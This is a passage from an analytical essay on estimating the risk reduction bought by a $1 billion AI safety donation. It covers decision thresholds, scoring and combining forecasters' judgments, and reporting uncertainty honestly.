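At $100 million per basis point, the gift has to be worth at least 10 basis points, and the rules give different answers about whether it is. If the gift has no chance of doing harm, every rule except the last rates it more than ten times as highly as malaria nets. If it has a 2% chance of doing harm, a donor who is cautious about the size of the risk reduction should also choose the nets.

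Even if the optimistic scenario contributed nothing, the second judge's mean would still be 3 basis points, twice what the gift needs to beat malaria nets in Duffy's comparison. But her comparison counts lives, and the running example also includes permanent disempowerment. If only half of the catastrophes that the gift might prevent would kill everyone, the 3 basis points become 1.5, which equals the required level.

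Diminishing returns could also change the answer. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* guesses that donations on top of tens of billions would achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion. A hundredfold cut would reduce the mean of 13 to 0.13, about the same as malaria nets. Cage-free campaigns for hens may be harder to beat, since they are more than ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets under Rethink Priorities' assumptions about how much animals can suffer.

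Rethink Priorities describes a sensible compromise in *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty*. It plans to keep calculating expected values, but also to check options against other decision rules and look for options that do well under most of the rules.

### Sempere's two thresholds

Sempere proposes two price thresholds that would let a funder decide easy cases without a full comparison. The funder should eagerly fund any project that lowers the risk for about $5.4 million or less per basis point, and reject any that costs more than about $3 billion per basis point.

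The lower price comes from his model in which funders spend their whole budget and remove all the risk. With $9 billion and a risk of 18%, for example, they would pay $5 million for each of the 1,800 basis points. A project at that price is therefore as cost-effective as one that could remove all the risk within the budget.

The higher price comes from Sempere's model of humanity mobilising against a catastrophe that is otherwise certain, with wages of $20,000 to $200,000 a year. Using the geometric mean of each range in the model, about 32 million people work for 16 years at $63,000 a year, costing roughly $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points of risk. A project that costs more than this per basis point couldn't solve the problem even if everyone helped. Sempere concedes that a limit for humanity doesn't strictly apply to a small donor, but he treats a higher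 price as a sign of gross inefficiency.

The two headline figures use different statistics. The $5.4 million is a mean and the $3 billion is a median.

| Threshold | Median cost per basis point | Mean cost per basis point | Mean effect per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund eagerly | $4.2 million | $5.4 million | 288 bp |
| Reject | $3.2 billion | $6.6 billion | 0.66 bp |

A donor with a fixed sum should use the last column, because it averages the effect instead of the cost. The second judge's 13 basis points fall well between the two thresholds, so neither threshold settles the decision. Even the optimistic scenario of 100 basis points wouldn't qualify for eager funding.

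The lower threshold is also out of date. Sempere assumed funders had $3 billion to $15 billion. If they had $100 billion and faced a 25% risk, the same reasoning would give a threshold of $40 million per basis point, or 25 basis points per $1 billion. The optimistic scenario would then easily meet the threshold, but the mean of 13 basis points still wouldn't.

Neither threshold measures the value of averting a catastrophe. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If each person has 40 years left and a year of life is worth $50,000, that reduction is worth $1.6 trillion. If each life is instead valued at the $5,000 a good health charity needs to save one, the reduction is worth $4 billion. A society could use the first figure to decide how much to give up to survive, and a donor could use the second to choose between AI safety and malaria nets. But neither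 figure justifies paying $1 billion for one basis point if the same money can buy 13 elsewhere. A donor choosing between AI safety projects should buy the cheapest reductions first until the money runs out.

### Thorstad's objections

Many people justify paying for tiny reductions in risk by pointing to the enormous number of people who could live in the future. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that these calculations often go wrong in three ways, and that correcting the errors greatly reduces the value of lowering the risk.

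**They confuse the risk in one period with the risk over all time.** The gift lowers the risk before 2100 by 0.13 percentage points. If humanity faced a 25% risk of extinction in every century, its chance of surviving 100 centuries would be about 3 in 10 trillion, and the gift would raise that chance by less than one in a quadrillion.

**They leave out background risk.** A civilisation that survives AI may still end in a later catastrophe. If the risk is the same every century and a civilisation survives this one, its expected lifespan in centuries, counting this one, is 1 divided by the risk. That is four centuries at a risk of 25% and 100 at a risk of 1%. Lowering this century's risk by 13 basis points therefore adds about half a year of expected civilisation in the first case and 13 years in the second. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) concludes that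 pessimism about risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, though many advocates assume the opposite.

Populations can level off or shrink, but a calculation may assume that people will fill all the space available to them. If the long-run population is two billion instead of eight billion, each future century will have a quarter as many people.

The usual reply to the point about background risk is that this century may be unusually dangerous. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century once humanity has learned to control AI, surviving this century is worth about 1,000 centuries instead of four. Even a 1% chance of this raises the expected number from four to about 14. But about 10 of those 14 centuries come from a 1% probability, so the reply depends on the kind of reasoning that the donor was already unsure about.

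An estimate can also leave out the distant future. Duffy's comparison with malaria nets counts only the next few generations, so Thorstad's objections barely affect it. Those objections are much stronger against the claim that existential risk is overwhelmingly more important than anything else.

### Paying for information

The donor may not have to choose now. Suppose a study could show for certain whether the optimistic scenario is true. If each basis point of risk reduction is worth $100 million, a gift that lowers the risk by 100 basis points has a net benefit of $9 billion in that scenario. The gift loses money in the other scenarios, so a donor who waits for the study gives only if the optimistic scenario is true. The expected net benefit of waiting is therefore 10% of $9 billion, or $900 million, compared with $300 million for giving immediately. This makes the study worth up to $600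 million.

No real study would be that good. Suppose a study gives a positive result 80% of the time if the optimistic scenario is true and 20% if it is false. A positive result raises the scenario's probability from 10% to 31%, which justifies the gift, and a negative result lowers it to 2.7%, which doesn't. The expected net benefit with this study is $600 million, so even this study is worth up to $300 million.

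Waiting has a downside too, because research may come too late to influence the most dangerous systems. In this example, waiting for a free but imperfect study is better than giving now unless the delay would cut the gift's effect by more than about 35%. A donor who expects such systems within a few years might reasonably think the loss would be larger than that.

A study is worth paying for only if its result could change the donor's decision. A risk-neutral donor whose only alternative is malaria nets should make the gift whether or not the optimistic scenario is true, so they shouldn't pay anything for this study.

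A study can test some of the steps between the money and the reduction in risk, though it can't observe the reduction directly. Sempere suggests comparing applicants a fellowship barely accepted with those it barely rejected, to see whether the accepted ones do better. The donor could also fund part of the programme first, say with $100 million, and release the rest only if AI companies adopt some of the resulting methods. This causes little delay, and the first $100 million probably lowers the risk by more than the last.

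## Testing judges and combining their answers

If the donor releases $100 million, the judges can forecast whether AI companies will adopt the resulting methods, and the donor can score those forecasts once the outcome is known. Nobody will ever be able to score the judges' estimates of how much the money lowers the risk of catastrophe. Their record on questions with known answers is useful only to the extent that those questions resemble the one about catastrophe.

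In the four-step chain for the $1 billion gift, a funder can see whether the money produces a safety technique and whether AI companies adopt it, but not whether somebody else would have produced the technique anyway. The last two steps concern the catastrophe itself and will never give a result that anyone can score.

Judges can forecast many related questions whose answers will become known, such as how many fellows will take jobs in AI safety, whether a legislature will pass a testing requirement by a given date, or what score an AI system will reach on a benchmark. They can also give ranges for almost any number that someone will later publish. Each question needs a deadline and a source that will settle it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and could learn little from them, partly because many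 were too vague to judge.

### Coverage and a proper score

The coverage of a set of 90% ranges is the share of them that contain the true answer. In the example below, two invented judges forecast five results of a grant, one with narrow ranges and the other with wide ones.

| Result after one year | Outcome | Narrow range | Score | Wide range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 30 | 20–40 | 0.30 | 10–100 | 1.00 |
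| Lawmakers who sign a letter | 90 | 100–200 | 1.22 | 50–500 | 1.00 |
| Staff hired | 12 | 10–20 | 0.30 | 5–50 | 1.00 |
| Companies using a tool | 6 | 2–4 | 3.82 | 1–10 | 1.00 |
| Money from other donors ($ million) | 3 | 2–4 | 0.30 | 1–10 | 1.00 |
| **Coverage and average score** | | **60%** | **1.19** | **100%** | **1.00** |

Coverage alone is easy to game, because a judge who answers "1 to 1,000,000" every time will almost never miss. The score therefore penalises width as well as misses, and lower is better:

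score = log₁₀(upper end / lower end) + 20 × log₁₀(miss factor)

The miss factor is how many times too large or too small the nearest end of the range was, or 1 if the range contains the outcome. On the fourth question, the width of the narrow judge's range adds 0.30 to the score, and the miss adds another 3.52 because the outcome was 1.5 times the upper end. The judge who always answers "1 to 1,000,000" would score 6.

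With a multiplier of 20, judges expect their best score when they state their real 5th and 95th percentiles. Raising the upper end of the range slightly always adds a small amount to the score, but reduces it by 20 times that amount if the outcome lies above the range. The expected increase and reduction are equal when the chance of a higher outcome is 1 in 20, which is the case at the 95th percentile. The same reasoning applies to the lower end. Statisticians call a score "proper" if judges expect to do best by reporting what they really believe.

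Five ranges are too few to show that a judge is poorly calibrated. Even if a judge is well calibrated, there is an 8% chance that the true value will fall outside at least two of five 90% ranges. If the judge with narrow ranges kept the same 60% coverage over 20 ranges, that would mean eight misses, and a well-calibrated judge would have only about a 1 in 2,400 chance of missing at least that many.

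If no single value lies in all of a group's ranges, at least one range must be wrong, so the ranges can be tested before anyone knows the answer. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, asked readers for 90% ranges on future AI results and found that, for one question, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half could be right. A funder can apply this test even to the effect of the gift. Suppose five judges have medians of 0.5, 2, 5, 20 and 200 basis points, and each gives a range from a third of the median to three times it. No single value lies in more than two of those ranges, so at least three of them must be wrong.

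### What grantmakers' forecasts show

The usual proper score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants by March 2022, such as a 70% chance that a group would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the 743 that staff had scored as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The predictions were reasonably well calibrated, except that events given a chance above 90% happened only a little more than half the time. There were only eight predictions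 in that range.

A reader of the forum version, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, commented that errors at both ends of the scale suggested overconfidence. For example, predictions averaging 6% came true 12% of the time. Prieto then fitted a line to the calibration curve and got a slope between 0.77 and 1.00. A slope of 1 would mean perfect calibration, and a lower slope suggests overconfidence.

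The forecasts were much worse at distinguishing successes from failures. Resolution, which measures this, was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Staff had spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts, so more effort might have improved them. The true figures could also be worse, because staff usually scored their own forecasts and hadn't yet scored 487 that were overdue.

This record is good evidence that grantmakers can learn to give sensible probabilities for ordinary milestones, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they can estimate the effect of money, because a group that hits every milestone might have done so without the grant. GiveWell has a similar record. It has results for 198 of the 660 grant forecasts it made from 2021 to 2023, and considers its score reasonable.

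### Accuracy on AI and views on extinction

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best test so far of whether more accurate forecasters give different estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found a correlation close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by then and their forecasts of long-term risks. A funder who kept only the most accurate judges would therefore have no reason to expect a higher or lower estimate of the baseline risk.

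Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public but were no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture and underestimated progress in AI. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, compared with 24.6% for experts.

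Forecasters made the same mistake about AI more recently. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, found by AI agents. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Of his five formal forecasts that he could check, three fell within his ranges and two were much too slow.

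Some forecasts were accurate or too fast. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecast for 2025 was nearly exact for the FrontierMath benchmark (40% against an actual 40.7%), though 20 points too low for a test of hacking skills. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. They later revised this to about 75%.

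Judges who underestimate AI progress will also misjudge what money can do, but the direction of the error is unclear. They may overrate programmes that train researchers over many years, since dangerous systems could arrive first. They may also underestimate how much research the nonprofits could soon buy from AI agents. Averaging the judges' answers won't remove either error if most of them make it.

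### Why a good record says little about the tail

The optimistic end of a judge's distribution consists of outcomes with a probability of 5% or less, and a normal forecasting record contains few of these. The number of resolved forecasts, n, needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that happens 1 time in 100 comes from

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The smallest n that works is 299. Exactly one such event in 299 forecasts would fit a true frequency anywhere from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54, so the funder would still learn little about whether 1 in 100 was right.

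Those forecasts also have to be roughly independent. If AI progress unexpectedly speeds up, 300 forecasts about AI benchmarks could all be wrong for the same reason, and the funder would have evidence from only one surprise.

The first judge's answers fit both a lognormal and a power law, but the power law gives ten times the lognormal's chance of an effect above 500 basis points. Even if the power law's figure of 1 in 200 were right and funders could observe the effects of gifts, they would need 598 gifts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one effect that large.

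Changing the score doesn't solve the problem. Forecasters of floods and storms sometimes use scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes, but *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains that a model trained on such a score can still be unreliable for extremes. The paper adds a penalty for errors in the tail, which sometimes makes the model less accurate overall. This method needs many past extremes to learn from, and a funder of AI safety doesn't have them. A judge's record can support the middle of their range, but the optimistic end has to be justified by the mechanism that would produce such a result.

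### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems could build far longer track records than people, because they can answer hundreds of questions cheaply. They are now about as accurate as the best humans on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

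Live contests avoid this problem and give a similar answer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. The four best individuals were still human. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents held first place and five of the top ten positions in another contest, the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the agents.

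These results don't cover questions like the effect of the $1 billion gift. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes three gaps:

- When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions (what happens if some event occurs) about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he consulted thought they were still behind top superforecasters.
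- At least one company tries to turn conditional forecasts into estimates of cause and effect by holding other variables fixed, but nobody has studied how well this works.
- Top human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that it would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

The institute is now testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, play it many times with and without one change, and compare the outcomes, which a funder can't do in the real world. Good results would make an AI forecaster's estimate of a grant's effect more credible, though a game with known rules is easier to forecast than the real world. For now, a funder can use AI systems to forecast milestones and treat their estimates of a grant's effect as coming from judges with no relevant track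 record.

### Five answers and three averages

Suppose five judges estimate the mean effect of the $1 billion gift at 0.5, 2, 5, 20 and 200 basis points. The table shows the ordinary (arithmetic) mean, the median and the geometric mean, which here is the fifth root of the answers' product.

| Rule | Combined answer (bp) | If the top answer doubles to 400 | If the bottom answer falls to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
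| Arithmetic mean | 45.5 | 85.5 | 45.4 |
| Geometric mean | 7.2 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 5 |

One judge's estimate accounts for 88% of the arithmetic mean. A donor who would pay $100 million per basis point needs the gift to reduce the risk by at least 10 basis points. The arithmetic mean meets that threshold, but the other two averages fall below it.

If each of the five judges is equally likely to be right, the expected fall in risk is the arithmetic mean of their answers, including the largest. But equal weights assume a 20% chance that the judge with the largest answer is right, and a donor may not believe that. If that judge's weight is cut to 5% and the other four share the rest equally, the mean falls to 16.5 basis points. It stays above 10 as long as that judge's weight is more than about 1.6%.

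The geometric mean is suitable when judges are all estimating the same number and their errors are multiplicative. If the true effect is 5 basis points, one judge might estimate 0.5 and another 50. Their geometric mean is 5, but their arithmetic mean is about 25, because the tenfold overestimate adds 45 basis points while the tenfold underestimate subtracts only 4.5. The drawback is that very low answers have more influence than they would in an arithmetic mean, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

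The geometric mean also estimates the median of what the donor should believe, so the donor still has to allow for remaining uncertainty. The five answers have a standard deviation of 2.29 on the natural-log scale. If their errors are independent, the combined estimate has a σ of 2.29/√5, or 1.02. A lognormal distribution with that σ and a median of 7.2 basis points has a mean of about 12 basis points, which is just enough to justify the gift.

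The median has the best record on questions whose answers are known. In the existential risk tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But the median isn't affected by how far the top answer is from the others, which is a serious problem if much of the benefit comes from rare, large effects. In a small panel, it can also change sharply when one judge is added or removed. Without the judge who said 0.5, for example, the median would be 12.5.

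A weighted arithmetic mean is the best of the three for this decision, because the donor cares about the expected effect and can state openly how much they trust each judge. Before choosing the weights, the donor should test the top judge's scenario the same way as any other optimistic scenario.

Some forecasting teams also "extremize" the pooled probability, moving it further from 50%. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* reports that the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters, did this successfully. Extremizing makes sense when several people with different evidence all lean the same way. One method raises the odds to a power, and a power of 1.5 turns 70% into 78%. The same formula would shrink an effect of 5 basis points to 0.11 basis points, so it is unsuitable here.

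### Cooke's weights

Cooke's classical method bases each judge's weight on test questions with known answers. Each judge states a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every question. If a judge is well calibrated, about 5% of the answers will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th, and 5% above. The method compares these expected shares, p, with the shares the judge actually got, s:

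I = Σ s × ln(s / p)

For N questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2NI. This is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated judge would do at least this badly by luck.

Suppose one judge's counts on ten test questions are 1, 4, 5 and 0 in the four intervals. Then I is 0.075 and the calibration score is 0.68. Another judge gives narrower ranges and has counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, so I is 0.75 and the score is 0.0018. The method weights each judge by this score multiplied by a measure of how informative the judge's ranges are, unless the score is below a cut-off, in which case the judge gets no weight. Even if the second judge passed the cut-off and had ranges that counted as twice as informative, the first judge would get about 190 times as much weight.

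Such lopsided weights make sense only if the test questions measure the right skill. Questions about the size of Anthropic's workforce would test knowledge of the industry, but to evaluate the gift, judges must estimate how much difference an action makes. Questions about the results of randomised trials would be closer to that task, such as how far a scholarship raised graduation rates or how many votes a canvassing campaign changed. A judge could still do well on these without knowing anything about AI safety, and ten questions can't test how well judges estimate the chance of extreme results. A cautious funder could use the scores to give less weight to badly calibrated judges and weight the others equally.

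### Choosing judges who know different things

In the Good Judgment Project, choosing good forecasters improved accuracy more than training forecasters, putting them in teams or combining their answers cleverly. The top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, scored 30% to 40% better than the whole group. A funder who needs forecasts of milestones should therefore select judges by their forecasting records.

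People who estimate the effect on extinction risk should at least be accurate on short-range questions, but the funder should also look for people who know about different steps between spending money and reducing the risk. Someone who has worked inside an AI company can judge what would lead it to adopt outside research. A grantmaker knows which good projects lack money, and a former official knows how often advocacy changes a law. The panel should include people who doubt that AI could kill everyone, because the people the field invites to its own surveys seldom doubt it. Staff of the nonprofits that would receive the money can supply facts, but they have a reason to give high estimates.

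Adding more judges helps much less if they rely on the same sources. When n judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Fifty are worth 1.96, and no panel of this kind can be worth more than two. The funder should ask judges which published estimates they had seen, and treat two people who both started from Linch Zhang's $100 million per basis point as little more than one. Asking the same AI model five times also gives much less than five independent answers. Adding weak judges can even do harm. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots.

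The funder should choose the panel and the rule for combining answers before seeing any estimates. Dropping the judge who estimated 200 basis points cuts the arithmetic mean from 45.5 to 6.9 basis points, so anyone who can remove judges afterwards can manipulate the result.

### When to leave the answers apart

If two judges have answered different questions, such as one about extinction alone and one about extinction or disempowerment, the funder should get them to answer the same question before averaging their answers. Judges may also understand the question the same way but disagree about how the world works. Suppose one thinks companies will ignore outside research and gives a 90% range of 0.1 to 1 basis point, while the other thinks companies will adopt it and gives 10 to 100 basis points. Taking the geometric mean of the two lower ends and of the two upper ends produces a range of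 1 to 10 basis points, but each judge thinks there is only about a 5% chance that the effect falls in that range.

Giving each judge's whole distribution half the weight is better, and gives a 90% range of about 0.13 to 78. This preserves the uncertainty, but a donor who sees only the range can't tell that almost all the probability is near the two ends, or that the disagreement is about what companies will do.

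In such a case the funder should keep both answers and find an early result that the judges expect to differ. For example, an optimistic judge might give a 60% chance that within two years two leading companies will adopt a method funded by the first $100 million, while a sceptical judge gives 5%. A funder who began by trusting them equally should put 92% on the optimist's view if the companies adopt such a method, and 30% if they don't.

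## Reporting the result without false precision

A funder could shorten the first judge's estimate to "$1 billion cuts risk by 13.3 bp". Readers who weren't involved in making the estimate couldn't tell from that sentence which risk it refers to, whether 13.3 is a guess or a measurement, or how likely the gift is to achieve much less.

The sentence would also describe the second judge almost perfectly, since both judges have a median of 5 basis points and a mean of about 13. But the second judge gives the gift a 30% chance of doing nothing and gets 77% of the mean from one optimistic scenario, while the first thinks the gift will almost certainly help a little. A donor might reasonably treat the two estimates differently, so the write-up needs to report more than an average.

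### A template

| Item | Entry for the $1 billion gift | Problem with the one-line version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How far the probability that AI kills everyone or permanently disempowers humanity before 2100 falls if a donor irrevocably gives AI safety nonprofits an extra $1 billion to spend from 2027 to 2029. Existing grantmakers choose the recipients, and other donors respond as they realistically would. | "Risk" could mean extinction alone, and "$1 billion" could mean computing power. |
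| Baseline risk | 25%, an assumption and not the judge's forecast | Readers can't work out what share of the risk the gift removes. |
| Mean | 10 basis points | "13.3" looks like a measurement, and nothing identifies it as a mean. |
| Median | 5 basis points | Readers may take 13.3 as typical, but the judge gives a smaller effect a 76% chance. |
| 90% range | 0.5 to 50 basis points | Readers can't see the hundredfold uncertainty. |
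| Chance of no effect | 3% or less | "Cuts" implies that the gift is sure to work. |
| Chance of harm | 2% | Few readers will guess that the gift could raise the risk. |
| Share of the mean from the best 5% of outcomes | 40% | Readers who doubt the optimistic cases can't discount them. |
| Judge and method | One adviser to donors, who hadn't seen the published estimates. An interviewer asked for percentiles and tested them with bets. The mean comes from a fitted lognormal. | An opinion looks like a research finding. |
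| Date | December 2026 | Readers can't tell whether the estimate is out of date. |

Filling in the template can expose problems with the judge's estimates. The judge listed several reasons why the money might make no difference, but gave a 5th percentile of 0.5, which implies only a 5% chance of a lower value. Subtracting the 2% chance of harm leaves at most a 3% chance that the money makes no difference. The interviewer should ask the judge about this before anyone publishes the result.

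Several entries follow *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) wrote for the European Food Safety Authority. It advises scientists to attach a probability to every range and to say whether the central estimate is a mean or a median, because "best estimate" is ambiguous. Without the probability, a reader could take 0.5 to 50 as the middle half of a lognormal instead of the middle 90%, and would then calculate a mean of about 1,700 basis points, or two thirds of the entire risk.

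Many readers will repeat only one sentence, so the funder should also write a one-sentence summary of the result, such as "In December 2026 one adviser estimated that the gift would lower an assumed 25% risk of AI catastrophe by 10 basis points on average, and was 90% certain that the reduction would be between 0.5 and 50 basis points."

### Rounding

The judge moved the 95th percentile from 30 to 50 during the interview. If it had stayed at 30, with the same median, the mean would have been 9 basis points instead of 13.3, so the decimal place is meaningless. One significant figure is usually enough for a published estimate. Rounding to one figure changes a number by at most a factor of 1.5, while one standard deviation of the judge's uncertainty is a factor of 4. If the 90% range spans more than a factor of about 1,000, the nearest power of ten is precise enough.

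Round numbers also show readers that an estimate is approximate. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, notes that speakers use round numbers to signal less commitment when they don't know the exact value.

The funder should round only at the end. If each basis point is worth $100 million, a mean of 13.3 basis points gives the gift a net benefit of $330 million, and rounding the mean to 10 eliminates that benefit. The funder should use 13.3, which is still the better estimate, but should recognise that the decision is close if rounding can reverse it.

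Replacing numbers with words loses far more information. On the food authority's scale, any probability from 10% to 33% is "unlikely", so a gift would have to cut a 25% risk by more than 15 percentage points before the word changed. Words can also mislead people about the probability. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that US military chiefs privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success. The chiefs told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", and he took that to mean the odds were good.

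The same study rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events to measure how much accuracy is lost by using coarse categories. Sorting the forecasts into seven equal bins made superforecasters' average error score 40% worse, but untrained forecasters' only 0.5% worse. The forecasts were made 76 days ahead on average, so the result may not apply to forecasts about the year 2100. Still, it suggests that a funder should keep a careful forecaster's exact numbers on file, even if the published numbers are rounded.

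### Charts and sensitivity tables

A chart of the judge's distribution should use a logarithmic axis, as the interview did, with labels at 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and a note that each step is tenfold. The curve looks symmetrical on this axis, which hides the gap between the mean and the median, so the chart should mark both. A logarithmic axis can't show zero or negative effects, so their probabilities need separate bars at the side. The height of the curve should represent probability per tenfold step. If it represented probability per basis point instead, the peak would move from 5 to 0.7 and the area under the curve would no longer match the probability.

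The funder can vary the two or three most important assumptions to show how much the answer depends on them, which a chart of one distribution can't do. The table gives the judge's mean, in basis points, for different baseline risks and 95th percentiles. It keeps the median at 5 basis points for a 25% baseline, assumes the gift removes the same share of the risk at every baseline, and caps the reduction at the full baseline risk.

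| 95th percentile at a 25% baseline | Baseline of 5% | Baseline of 25% | Baseline of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 14 |
| **50** | 2.7 | **13** | 27 |
| 200 | 10 | 50 | 100 |

The third assumption is the chance of harm. If there were a 30% chance of harm, and that harm were as large on average as the benefit, every figure would shrink by 60%. The table keeps two significant figures because readers will want to compare its entries with the 10 basis points the donor requires.

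*Economic Evaluation of Environmental Health Interventions to Support Decision Making* also describes threshold analysis, which means finding the input value that would change the decision. If only one assumption changes at a time, the gift stops being worth $100 million per basis point when the 95th percentile is below about 35, the baseline risk is below about 19%, or the chance of equally large harm is above about 12%. A sceptical reader may find these thresholds more useful than the estimate, because the reader only has to judge whether each input is more likely to be above or below its threshold.

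### When a wide range misleads

A judge who wants to seem humble might widen a range of 0.5–50 to 0.1–100. If the funder fits a lognormal to those ends, the median falls from 5 to about 3, but the mean rises from 13 to 29, which makes the gift look about twice as good. The judge should therefore set the ends of the range at percentiles they have tested, not at round numbers that feel safe.

If the write-up gives only the ends of a range, readers also have to guess how likely the values in between are. Someone who thinks every value from 0.5 to 50 is equally likely will put the mean at about 25. Hart and colleagues warn that people tend to focus too much on one end, which is a reason to give a central estimate as well. Earlier research found that Americans' beliefs about climate change and gun laws influenced how they interpreted ranges on those subjects. Similarly, a supporter of AI safety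 might see 50 as the realistic figure, while a critic might see 0.5 as realistic.

The write-up should also explain that the range of 0.5 to 50 basis points per $1 billion describes one judge's uncertainty about the effect of the whole gift. Readers might otherwise think that some nonprofits achieve 0.5 and others achieve 50.

### How readers respond to uncertainty

Funders may worry that admitting so much uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with four online experiments on 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, participants read that the UK had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

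Across the four online experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for verbal statements of uncertainty. Ranges had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced the number. Adding only "estimated" or "around" didn't lower trust or make the number seem more uncertain. Among 1,531 BBC readers, a range made the unemployment rate seem less certain without measurably reducing trust.

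In one of the experiments, halving or doubling the width of the range had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. Readers might react to "0.5 to 50" much as they would to "4 to 6", so the write-up should point out that the top of the first range is 100 times the bottom. The widest range in these experiments was 17,000 to 215,000, a factor of about 13, so they didn't test whether a hundredfold range would damage trust more.

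Those numbers described the present or recent past, but later work also covers forecasts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) report in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* that giving ranges did little harm to trust among 10,519 people in 12 countries who read about current COVID-19 statistics. The result was similar for projections of future deaths. Vague statements that the numbers were uncertain could reduce trust in both the numbers and their source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found no overall effect on trust in the source.

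Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 experiments in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* and found that most of the negative effects of communicating uncertainty came from presenting it as conflict between scientists. A funder whose judges give estimates that differ a hundredfold should therefore expect to lose some credibility by reporting the disagreement. But hiding it would keep the most important fact about the estimate from donors.

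Vague wording can also change what people do. *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) found, in an experiment with 200 people in the UK, that participants valued a lottery ticket less when its chance of winning was described as "likely" than when it was given as 75%. This held even for people who understood the word as intended. The effect appeared only at medium and high probabilities, so it may not apply to a gift with a 1 in 770 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

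### Manski's argument

In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), the economist Charles Manski criticises researchers who report exact predictions that their evidence can't support. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost the US government. In 2017 it predicted that a health care bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski suggests that it publish the 10th and 90th percentiles.

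Manski argues that policymakers who believe a prediction is exact will see no reason to pay for better research or to diversify their policies. A donor who believed the risk reduction was exactly 13.3 basis points would see no point in releasing $100 million first and waiting for results. He also thinks people are more likely to trust researchers who are open about what they don't know.

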